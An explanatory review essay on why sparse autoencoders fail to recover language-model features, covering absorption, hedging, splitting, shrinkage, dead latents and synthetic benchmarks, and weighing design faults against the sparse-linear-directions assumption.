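# Are the failures of sparse autoencoders due to their design or to the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions?

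## What does a sparse autoencoder assume, and what goes wrong with it?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. At each layer, a language model computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. These vectors, often thousands of numbers long, are the model's activations. A single coordinate often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, so the coordinates are hard to interpret one by one. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing the model represents, such as French text or the mention of a dog.

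Sparse autoencoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the family of methods they belong to as the most popular unsupervised way of decomposing a network, but also discusses its limitations at length. Laboratories have still spent heavily on sparse autoencoders. Google's Gemma Scope, a public release of more than 400 of them, used over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). The dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn have recurring faults, and researchers disagree about whether better engineering would remove them or whether the method rests on a wrong assumption about activations.

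### Features and superposition

A feature, in what follows, is a property or variable that the network itself represents. In the picture behind sparse autoencoders, each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $v_i$ in the space of activations and a value $f_i$ on each input, and the activation $x$ is the total:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, v_i$$

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more features than the few thousand dimensions it has. The superposition hypothesis is that the network fits them in by letting their directions overlap.

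Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Reading $f_1$ as the positive part of $h$ and $f_2$ as the negative part gives the right values whenever at most one feature is present. When both are present, $h$ is 0 and both are read as absent. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on one input in ten thousand. A purely linear rule does much worse, leaving at least half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are. So superposition works only if few features are active together, and recovering the features well requires a nonlinear step.

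### The autoencoder

The autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers into a much longer vector $z$ of $m$ numbers, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c$$

The entries of $z$ are the latents. The columns of $D$, usually scaled to length one, are the atoms, and together they form the dictionary. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity, in the original design the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to minimise

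$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

over a large collection of activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, charges for activity at a rate $\lambda$. Ideally the charge would fall on the number of active latents, known as L0, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write the loss that way. A count has no useful gradient to train on, though, so practitioners put something smoother in its place. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input.

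A small example shows what the arithmetic does. Let activations have three numbers and let the dictionary hold four atoms:

$$a_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad a_2 = (0, 1, 0), \quad a_3 = (0, 0, 1), \quad a_4 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$$

Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each atom and keeps the two largest results. For $x = (1.2, 1.6, 3)$, the four dot products are 1.2, 1.6, 3 and 2. The encoder keeps the 3 and the 2, and the decoder returns $3a_3 + 2a_4 = (0, 0, 3) + (1.2, 1.6, 0)$, which is exactly $x$.

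But $1.2a_1 + 1.6a_2 + 3a_3$ is also exactly $x$. It uses three latents with a total magnitude of 5.8, against two latents with a total of 5, so either kind of penalty is lower for the two-latent version. That version is right if the network has a feature along $a_4$. If the network instead has separate features along $a_1$ and $a_2$ that happened to occur together, the two-latent version contains a combination that the network may never treat as a unit. The reconstruction error is zero for both versions, so it can't be used to choose between them.

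### Three claims in one assumption

The sparse linear dictionary assumption combines three claims about activations. Additivity means that an activation is a sum of contributions from separate features. One-dimensionality means that each contribution is a fixed direction times a single number. Sparsity means that only a few of those numbers are nonzero on any one input. Shi and colleagues add two more assumptions, that a feature sits within one layer and that the data determine a single dictionary. These two affect whether anyone can recover and interpret the features, but they don't change the formula.

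For years the field used the name "linear representation hypothesis" for two claims at once: that features combine by addition, and that each feature is one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues disputed only the second claim, and discussion of their paper led Chris Olah of Anthropic to separate the two in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah conceded that the definition in Anthropic's earlier work on superposition had conflated them. He proposed that "linear" should mean only that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature makes it more intense, which allows a feature to have more than one dimension.

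Consider a network that stores the day of the week as a point on a circle, in the plane of two directions $v_1$ and $v_2$. (Whether real models do so is a matter for experiment.) The contribution to the activation is

$$r\,(\cos\theta\; v_1 + \sin\theta\; v_2)$$

where the angle $\theta$ fixes the day and the radius $r$ fixes how strongly the network represents it. This contribution adds to everything else in the activation, and doubling $r$ leaves the day unchanged, so the feature is linear in Olah's sense. It is also plainly two-dimensional, because no single direction, however scaled, gives both Tuesday and Friday. Olah describes each point on such a shape as defining a ray from the origin, which behaves just like a one-dimensional feature with its meaning locked to that point. This has an awkward consequence for the evidence. A linear probe, a classifier that looks for one named property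 along one direction, will find "Tuesday" perfectly well whether the network has a Tuesday direction or a weekday circle. Successful vector arithmetic on word embeddings and many successful probes support additivity and scaling, and say much less about one-dimensionality.

The circle can't be split into two one-dimensional features, one for each axis, under the definition Engels and colleagues propose. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are either statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or never active together. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, and their example of parts that are never active together is a code with a separate axis for each breed of dog. A circle meets neither condition, because knowing $\cos\theta$ leaves at most two possible values for $\sin\theta$,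 and both coordinates are nonzero at almost every point. Engels and colleagues therefore keep additivity and sparsity and give up only one-dimensionality. Their revised formula is $x = \sum_i V_i f_i$, where $f_i$ may be a low-dimensional vector and $V_i$ is a matrix with a column for each of its dimensions.

Olah was less sure how to distinguish multidimensional features from one-dimensional ones, since one can probably describe any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. Continuity would be some reason to prefer the multidimensional description. For example, if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the days would also have meaning.

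Additivity would fail if a short vector along some direction meant "cat" and a long vector along the same direction meant "dog", or if the contribution of "red" changed with the object that is red. Researchers can study what a layer does to each feature separately because multiplying a sum by a weight matrix $M$ gives $M\sum_i f_i v_i = \sum_i f_i\, M v_i$. They could not do this without additivity, and Olah's note describes the result as "back to the drawing board". By contrast, Olah thinks most existing work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change.

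### Some features, or all of them

The claims above concern the form a feature takes. A separate question is how much of the network consists of such features. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argued that people conflate two answers. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space, while in the strong version all or nearly all of them are. Smith thought the weak version had considerable evidence but the strong version was speculative. Sharkey and colleagues take a similar view. They cite three kinds of support for the weak version: working probes, steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations) and the readable latents of sparse autoencoders. They also cite work showing that the strong version is false for some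 models.

Smith also distinguished a third idea, that every atom has a meaning a person could understand in isolation. A network might keep an internal counter, like the loop variable in a program. The counter could be a perfectly good direction and still look meaningless to someone who examines only the texts on which it is active. If the strong version and this third idea both hold, a big enough dictionary of atoms would describe the whole model. Smith doubted that and gave a toy case in which a network represents coloured shapes with six features, three for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with room to spare can instead learn nine atoms, one for each combination, in which case the bigger dictionary describes how the network works less accurately. Smith also objected that some knowledge may have no representation to find. A chess program can move knights correctly by using a tangle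 of heuristics, with no "knight rule" written anywhere inside it.

Smith points out that a sparse autoencoder can be useful even if only the weak version holds. But its loss function penalizes any part of the activation that the atoms fail to reconstruct. If part of the activation is not made of sparse directions, even a perfect autoencoder must either leave that part out or approximate it with atoms that match no feature.

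### The failures

The L1 penalty causes *shrinkage*, a systematic underestimate of how strongly a feature is present. For a single atom whose true coefficient is 2, the loss is $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ the best value is 1.8, even though the atom is exactly right.

*Dead latents* do not fire on any input. A ReLU latent whose incoming signal is always negative outputs zero and gets no gradient from the loss, so ordinary training cannot revive it. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats these two faults together as weaknesses of L1 training. Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive in a dictionary that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

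*Splitting* spreads one feature over several narrower latents, and the number of latents usually increases as the dictionary grows. For example, separate latents for Siamese, Persians and Maine Coons can replace a single latent for cats. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes splitting to sparsity pressure on a dictionary that is large relative to the number of dimensions the activations occupy. Not everyone considers splitting a fault, since the model may also have features for the breeds.

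*Absorption* is harder to spot. It happens when a general latent stops firing where a more specific latent has taken over its contribution. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, one latent responded to words beginning with S but stayed at zero on "short", because a latent for that word carried the information. Someone who read only the texts on which the general latent fires most strongly would take it for a reliable detector of words beginning with S and miss the exception.

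In *hedging*, an autoencoder with fewer latents than features merges correlated features into one latent. Shi and colleagues trace this to the reconstruction term of the loss. When two features tend to occur together, a latent that mixes them leaves less error than one that represents only one of them.

*Disagreement between runs* means that two autoencoders trained on the same activations, from different random starting points, learn different dictionaries. Researchers usually count an atom as shared if the other dictionary has an atom whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, Paulo and Belrose found only 30% of atoms shared, a figure that Delisle and Tan (2026) cite in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Leask and colleagues found 94% shared for two small dictionaries of 3,072 latents. These rates differ too much for any single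 rate to describe sparse autoencoders in general. The disagreement matters because it raises the question of identifiability, which is whether the data and the objective determine a single dictionary.

The *residual*, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, and it matters to the network's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues recount that when OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent autoencoder, its language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of the computing power. The residual can also be large even when the usual score, the percentage of variance explained, is high. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, and the autoencoders missed 33% of the variance outside it.

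### Where the fault can lie

A sparse autoencoder can fail because of its encoder, its optimisation, its objective, the form of its atoms, or the decision to reconstruct activations at all.

The encoder has to work out in one pass which few atoms make up an activation. Classical sparse coding instead solves a new optimisation problem for every input, and can do much better. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, distinguish features that a network represents linearly from features that a linear map can read back. If $k$ features are active at once, the number of dimensions that suffices for the best nonlinear methods grows roughly in proportion to $k$, but for a single linear map it has to grow nearly as $k^2$. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple cut-off, so a network could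 satisfy additivity, one-dimensionality and sparsity and still pack its features too tightly for this encoder to recover. One defence of keeping the encoder weak, which Shi and colleagues trace to early work at Anthropic and which seems to be untested, is that the network's own layers are not much more powerful, so the network may be unable to use a feature that takes an elaborate solver to extract.

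Optimisation causes a failure when training stops at a dictionary with a higher loss than the best one available. This can happen because the loss has many local minima, and the one a run reaches depends on its initialisation. If even the dictionary with the lowest loss is wrong, the cause is the objective. Shrinkage is the clearest example, because further training would not move that 1.8 back to 2.

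Each atom in a sparse autoencoder is a single direction, so the design assumes that features are one-dimensional. To cover the weekday circle with a few fixed axes, the autoencoder would need two active latents for most days. The penalty is lower if many atoms are spread around the circle and each covers one stretch of it, and Engels and colleagues predict this outcome from the loss function. Finally, some critics conclude that activations may be the wrong thing to reconstruct, because squared error weights a direction by its variance regardless of how later layers use it.

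Faults in the encoder and the optimisation, and most faults in the objective, are faults of design. A fault in the form of the atoms counts against the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions. Fixing either the design or the assumption would not remove a fault in the target. The sparsity penalty is hard to classify because it is both an engineering choice and an assumption about the network. If a layer has a dense component, active on most inputs, the penalty will tend to push it into the residual however good the training is.

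To test whether a failure requires a false assumption, a researcher can train an autoencoder on artificial activations generated from a known list of directions, so that all three claims hold by construction. A failure that appears in this test can occur even when the assumption is true. However, the same symptom in a language model may have another cause, and artificial data can leave out correlations that real features have.

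There is reason to suspect the assumption when a failure persists with the lowest-loss dictionary and the best possible code for each input, but shrinks when the atoms take a different form. The first condition alone isn't enough, because the objective or the target could also cause the failure. The failure could also shrink just because the new atoms have more freedom. A two-dimensional unit carries two numbers each time it fires, so a fair comparison has to keep the total count of these numbers equal.

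Delisle and Tan describe a failure that can be traced partly to the training objective. In the middle layers of the models they studied, between 70 and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction because of a few abnormally large values. One atom can reconstruct such a direction, and so can several atoms whose perpendicular components cancel. For example, the vector $(10, 0)$ is 10 times $(1, 0)$, and it is also 6.25 times $(0.8, 0.6)$ plus 6.25 times $(0.8, -0.6)$. TopK penalizes neither version as long as the number of active latents stays within its limit, so different runs settled on different sets of atoms. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, only 6.4% of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most had a match in another run. Delisle and Tan then added a penalty on magnitude, which is 12.5 for the two-atom version and 10 for the one-atom version. Agreement rose to 94.9%, while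 sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Changing the objective was enough here because ordinary atoms can represent a single direction.

However, it was enough only for the most important latents. When Delisle and Tan instead removed the dominant direction before training, agreement across the whole dictionary was still between 44% and 68%, depending on the model. Poor optimisation could explain the remaining disagreement, or the network could store some information in planes and larger subspaces that have no correct set of axes.

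Both kinds of cause can affect the same latents. If a network does store weekdays on a circle, one-dimensional atoms fit the circle badly because the assumption is wrong in that case. The penalty is then lower for many narrow atoms than for a few broad ones, and the random starting point influences where on the circle each atom settles, so a second run may divide the same circle in different places.

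## Do the failures occur even when the assumption is true?

Several groups have trained sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built as sparse sums of known directions. Small autoencoders recover those directions when the features switch on independently and the sparsity setting is right. They stop recovering the directions when the features are related the way concepts are in real text, where some concepts imply others and many tend to occur together.

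### Why absorption lowers the loss

Absorption follows from simple arithmetic, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption*. Let $f_1$ stand for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for "is the word *short*", two directions of length one at right angles. Since "short" starts with S, $f_2$ is active only when $f_1$ is. An input is therefore $f_1$ alone, with probability $p_{10}$, or $f_1 + f_2$, with probability $p_{11}$, or neither. Now take a family of autoencoders with two latents, indexed by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

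$$\text{encoder rows: } f_1 - \delta f_2,\;\; f_2 \qquad\qquad \text{atoms: } f_1,\;\; f_2 + \delta f_1$$

At $\delta = 0$ each latent tracks one feature. On the input $f_1$ the latents are 1 and 0 whatever $\delta$ is, and the decoder returns $f_1$. On the input $f_1 + f_2$ the latents are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

So every member of the family reconstructs every input perfectly, and only the penalty separates them. The latents sum to 1 on the first input and to $2 - \delta$ on the second, which gives an average penalty of

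$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

With $p_{11} = 0.2$ and $p_{10} = 0.3$, the penalty falls from 0.7 at $\delta = 0$ to 0.5 at $\delta = 1$. When $\delta = 1$, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", and the atom for "short" contains the whole S direction.

Part of this fall in the penalty comes from letting the second atom grow, since a longer atom needs a smaller latent. If atoms keep length one, the second latent must be $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, and the penalty at $\delta = 1$ is $0.3 + 0.2\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.58. The penalty still falls over the whole range from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$. A penalty on the number of active latents is also lower at $\delta = 1$, where "short" needs one latent instead of two. TopK has no penalty, but absorption frees a slot for another latent, which reduces the reconstruction error.

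Chanin and colleagues then trained autoencoders with four latents on four features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature (the child) fired only with another (the parent), it learned the absorbed solution for that pair but still recovered the other two features. Two changes to the data made the absorption partial. When the parent's strength varied somewhat, its latent fired at 0.22 for a true value of 1 and not at all for a true value of 0.75. When the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fell to 0.67 on inputs that contained both. A variant of TopK also showed absorption, on a slightly larger set of features.

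The derivation compares dictionaries within only one family, so it doesn't prove that a dictionary with full absorption is the best of all possible dictionaries or that training will reach it. It assumes that the features are at right angles and have fixed strengths, and that one is always active when the other is. It also leaves out shrinkage: when $\lambda$ is positive, the dictionary with the lowest loss does not reconstruct perfectly.

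*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general result. Dorrell analyses an idealised form of the L1 loss in which every input gets its best possible code, so a weak encoder can't cause the failures. He derives a condition that any two latents must meet at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. The condition depends on what one latent does while the other is off. Independent features easily meet this condition. But "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so it doesn't vary at all. Dorrell proves that no local optimum contains such a pair, whatever the angle between the two atoms, unless the atoms coincide. Stability returns if "dog" is split into breeds, or if absorption leaves a general latent that means roughly "a dog, but none of the breeds with their own latent". In both cases the nested features become mutually exclusive, and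 a better optimiser or encoder would not restore the nesting.

Dorrell checked 3,700 latents of an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small and found no pair that broke the condition. The loss would produce that result whether or not GPT-2 represents hierarchies, so the absence of nested latents is not evidence against nested features. Some pairs did break the condition when Dorrell ran the same autoencoder on code and on French and German Wikipedia, which differ from its training text, and these pairs tended to be hierarchical.

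### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

Spelling is a good test of absorption in a language model because the hierarchy is indisputable. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of words. They trained a linear probe for each letter and searched the Gemma Scope autoencoders for the latent closest to each probe. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases on which it fires). No autoencoder's latents matched the probes' F1 scores.

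The S latent that misses "short" had an F1 of 0.81 and belongs to an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the S direction from the atom, the effect disappeared, so the model was using the letter information in the atom.

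These proportions fit the derivation if the child feature is much stronger than its parent. If it is five times as strong, the sparsity penalty is $1 + 5 = 6$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, for a single combined latent. The combined latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the parent and fires at about five times the parent's strength. Absorption reduces the penalty by 0.9 here, compared with 0.59 when the two features are equally strong, so a latent for a whole word is likely to absorb weaker features.

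Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, as expected if sparsity pressure is the cause. Their count is conservative because it includes a case only if none of the main latents activate and one other latent clearly dominates. They also stopped at layer 17 of Gemma because by then the model has moved the letter information to another position in the text.

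### Too many latents, or too few

Splitting has a similar cause, because one atom pointing straight at an input reconstructs it with less total activation than two atoms that add up to it. Dorrell uses this kind of argument to show that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, an optimal solution can give each datapoint its own atom, except that points on the same ray share one and points very close to the decoder's offset need none. So even when a true list of features exists, widening the dictionary does not make an autoencoder trained with an L1 loss converge on it.

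A sparse autoencoder can give even a single one-dimensional variable two latents. Dorrell solved this case exactly and found that, when the penalty is small, a variable active more than half the time gets two latents with opposite directions. Autoencoders for Gemma 2 contain such pairs, whose latents fire on 10 to 50% of inputs.

Makelov and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, study surplus latents using a toy case in 100 dimensions. Each data point is either $\mu$ or $-\mu$, chosen by a coin flip, plus Gaussian noise. The only thing to discover is the result of the coin flip, so the ideal dictionary has two latents, one for each of $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Makelov and colleagues estimate the lowest combined loss that such a dictionary can reach at each strength of the penalty.

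When the sparsity penalty is small, a wider dictionary can reach a lower loss. The noise contributes about 100 to the average squared error, and two latents can remove hardly any of it. Two hundred latents, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis, can reconstruct all of the noise. This example breaks the assumption, because the noise is active in every dimension on every input and so isn't sparse. But it shows that a dictionary can reach a lower loss by fitting a dense background than by finding the one real distinction in the data.

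Hedging comes from having too few latents, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging*. A small case shows how the reconstruction error produces it. Suppose there are two features but only one latent, which fires with value 1 exactly when $f_1$ is present. The atom that minimises the squared error is the average activation when the latent is on minus the average when it is off:

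$$f_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\, f_2$$

If $f_2$ appears in half of the inputs that contain $f_1$ and in a tenth of the others, the best atom is $f_1 + 0.4 f_2$. This atom is wrong even though the encoder detects $f_1$ perfectly. If the features are independent, the best atom is $f_1$ alone. Adding a second latent for $f_2$ would also remove the reason to mix them.

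The second latent helps only if it can fire, so a low L0 can have the same effect as a narrow dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained autoencoders with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18 on artificial data with an average of 11 active features. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true features exactly. At 18 it mixed some features but still had many correct latents, while at 5 mixing affected every latent. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, even an L0 of 1.8 caused mixing. Where two features tended not to occur together, the mixture had a negative sign, as the bracket above would predict.

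Nobody knows the right L0 for a layer of a language model, and one value may not suit every feature. In the first-letter experiments, average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Rare letters such as Z scored best at the lowest L0 available. Width involves a similar tradeoff, because a wider dictionary is less prone to hedging but shows more absorption.

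### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a much larger test than the tiny examples so far, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. The most common features are active on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 2,000. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a child can fire only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together. The test also includes weaker correlations between features.

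Five autoencoder designs, each with 4,096 latents, were trained on 200 million samples, and each latent was scored as a detector of the feature it matched best. The Matryoshka design, which trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, had the highest average F1, about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974.

A probe is a linear map followed by a threshold, and so is each row of a standard sparse autoencoder's encoder. If probes can reach a score of 0.974, an encoder of this form could detect these features well, and the shortfall must come mostly from the weights that training selects. The comparison isn't exact, because the probes covered the 4,096 most frequent features and the latents could match rarer ones.

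One objection is that failure was certain from the start, because 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the dictionary too narrow on purpose, because they expect dictionaries for language models always to have fewer latents than there are true features. Their goal is clean recovery even with too few latents. That is a reasonable target for new methods, but it means the benchmark can't show how much of the shortfall would remain in a dictionary of the right size.

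Matching pursuit, another of the five designs, chooses its atoms one at a time and subtracts each atom's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the features' directions overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while the other designs explained less. However, its recovery of the true features got worse. It was apparently using chance overlaps between features to fit the activations. A more powerful encoder can therefore improve the reconstruction while making the dictionary worse.

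It is less certain which design does best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a separate run on the same benchmark, with different settings and another measure of similarity between true and learned directions. In that run, TopK had the highest similarity, 0.83 with 100 active latents, and the Matryoshka design had the lowest, 0.38. In the original experiments, the Matryoshka design scored highest on both direction and F1. In both sets of results, explained variance was a poor guide to how well a design recovered the true features. In the second run, TopK with 20 active latents and the related BatchTopK design with 100 each explained about 89 to 90% of the variance, yet their similarities to the true features were only 0.64 and 0.49.

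### Training that gets stuck

Absorption and hedging can lower the loss, so better training won't fix them. Other failures occur because training stops at a dictionary with a higher loss than the best available one. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has two latents, of which only the larger may fire, and must reconstruct two features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which almost never occur together. The ideal solution gives each feature its own latent and reconstructs each with zero error. Now suppose instead that the first latent fires with value 1 for both features, its atom is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the second latent is dead. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature. Given this encoder, $(0.5, 0.5)$ is the best atom because it is the average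 of the two inputs. Given this atom, 1 is the best value for the latent on either input. The second latent gets no gradient because it never fires. Training therefore stays at this solution, with one latent responding to two unrelated features.

This example explains why practitioners reinitialise dead latents or add a loss to revive them. These measures don't always work. In the SynthSAEBench experiments, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with a low L0 kept some latents that almost never fired, even with a revival loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took this as a sign that the autoencoders were stuck in poor local minima.

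Tang and colleagues also describe a failure in which many different dictionaries reach the lowest possible loss. They consider very sparse data, where on average at most one feature is active, and a loss that counts only reconstruction error. When there are more latents than features, training can end at a dictionary that has zero error but contains none of the true features. In absorption, by contrast, a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one. An extra term in the loss can sometimes break a tie, as Delisle and Tan's magnitude penalty did for the dominant direction in GPT-2. Tang and colleagues propose anchoring the learned directions to known features, which improved recovery in their experiments but requires knowing some of the features beforehand.

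### The encoder or the dictionary?

Sparse autoencoders might also fail because the encoder must find the active features in a single pass. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the code the encoder produces and the code a solver finds by working on each input separately. In principle, this gap could be large. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate that a nonlinear solver would need about 920 dimensions to recover a million features with 100 active at once. A purely linear readout would need about 20,000, by the bound from Garg and colleagues. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions, which is enough for the solver but far too few for the linear readout.

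Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to measure how much of the failure the encoder causes. They generated data from known random directions, with a fixed number of active features and more features than dimensions. During training, the first feature appeared only with features from one half of the list, and the test then paired it with features from the other half. An encoder that has learned which features usually occur together should do badly on this test, while a solver that works on each input separately should not.

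The solver was FISTA, a standard algorithm that starts with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly adjusts them together until they minimise the L1 loss. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly, from 50 features up to 10,000. A classifier trained on the coefficients it found was right about 97% of the time on the withheld combinations. The information could therefore be recovered, but the sparse autoencoders did much worse. Most of them levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even with plenty of dimensions, on a scale where 1 means that the latents match the true features perfectly.

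The main experiment kept each autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA. This made little difference, and the scores stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output didn't help either. A method that learns its own dictionary, by alternating between finding codes with FISTA and updating the atoms, scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on the smaller problems. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is learning the dictionary. The autoencoders' atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, so no solver could use them to find the right code.

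More training data helped the alternating method but not the autoencoders. With 100 features, the alternating method's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. The TopK and ReLU autoencoders stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 with up to 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU, a version that learns its firing threshold, got worse with more data.

Some of this may reflect how the autoencoders were set up. In the smaller experiments, the ReLU and JumpReLU versions had about 90% of their latents active when the true figure was about 10%. Their sparsity penalty was probably too weak, and a wrong L0 is enough to spoil a dictionary. TopK, whose L0 is fixed in advance, was the exception in the swapping experiment. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and it scored 0.87 on the withheld combinations. (That is hard to reconcile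 with the 0.35 to 0.45 it reached in the experiment on training data, which also had 100 features.)

With 5,000 features, TopK lost its advantage, and neither the autoencoders nor the alternating method found the right directions. These larger runs used only 5,000 training samples with ten active features each, so each feature appeared about ten times on average. SynthSAEBench, by comparison, used 200 million samples. A shortage of data could explain part of the failure in these runs.

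The swaps also don't test a one-pass encoder trained to work with the true dictionary, so they don't show how much the encoder would still hurt performance in that case. The probes on SynthSAEBench suggest that the effect is small when 34 features are active in 768 dimensions, but it could be much larger in a more crowded layer.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the alternating method on real activations, using eight text-classification tasks. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 atoms, a classifier trained on the method's codes averaged 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for TopK and 95.6% for the raw activations. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, it averaged 92.4%, compared with 92.2% for both TopK and the raw activations. These gains are small, and the tasks withheld no combinations. The results show that the method is practical at this size and keeps slightly more useful information than a sparse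 autoencoder does, but it is unknown whether its atoms match either model's features.

### From artificial data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw the broad conclusion from their benchmark that the bottleneck lies in the autoencoders and their training, not in the hypothesis about representations. The claim about autoencoders and training is right for their data. Absorption, splitting, hedging, dead latents and ties between dictionaries can all occur when activations are sparse sums of directions, so finding one of them in a language model is not, on its own, a good reason to reject the assumption.

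The benchmark's data was built to satisfy the assumption, so its results can't rule out the assumption as a cause of failures in language models. A language model could violate the assumption, for example by storing weekdays on a circle, and its autoencoder would still show feature absorption and hedging. The benchmark does reproduce several patterns seen in language models, including the advantage of probes over latents and the trade-off between precision and recall as L0 changes. Design faults could plausibly explain those patterns, but artificial data with curved features might reproduce them too.

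Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real features may not all be linear, and that they had to guess the number of features, how much they overlap and how strongly they correlate. They suggest building artificial datasets under rival hypotheses and checking which ones make autoencoders train as they do on a real model. They expect curved features to be the difficult case, because it is unclear what a dictionary of straight directions should learn from them.

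## Which failures have newer designs removed, and which remain?

Newer designs have largely removed shrinkage and dead latents. They have also reduced absorption, though this has led to some hedging. Two autoencoders trained from different starting points still learn noticeably different dictionaries, and researchers disagree about why. In all of these designs, each atom is still a single direction, so the failures they remove can be fixed without giving up the assumption that features are one-dimensional.

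### Shrinkage and dead latents

Two 2024 designs by Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid shrinkage by penalizing a latent only for being active, regardless of its value. In a Gated autoencoder, one part of the encoder determines whether a latent is active and another determines its value, and the penalty applies only to the first part. In JumpReLU, each latent has a learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and the rest pass through unchanged, and the penalty depends on the number of active latents.

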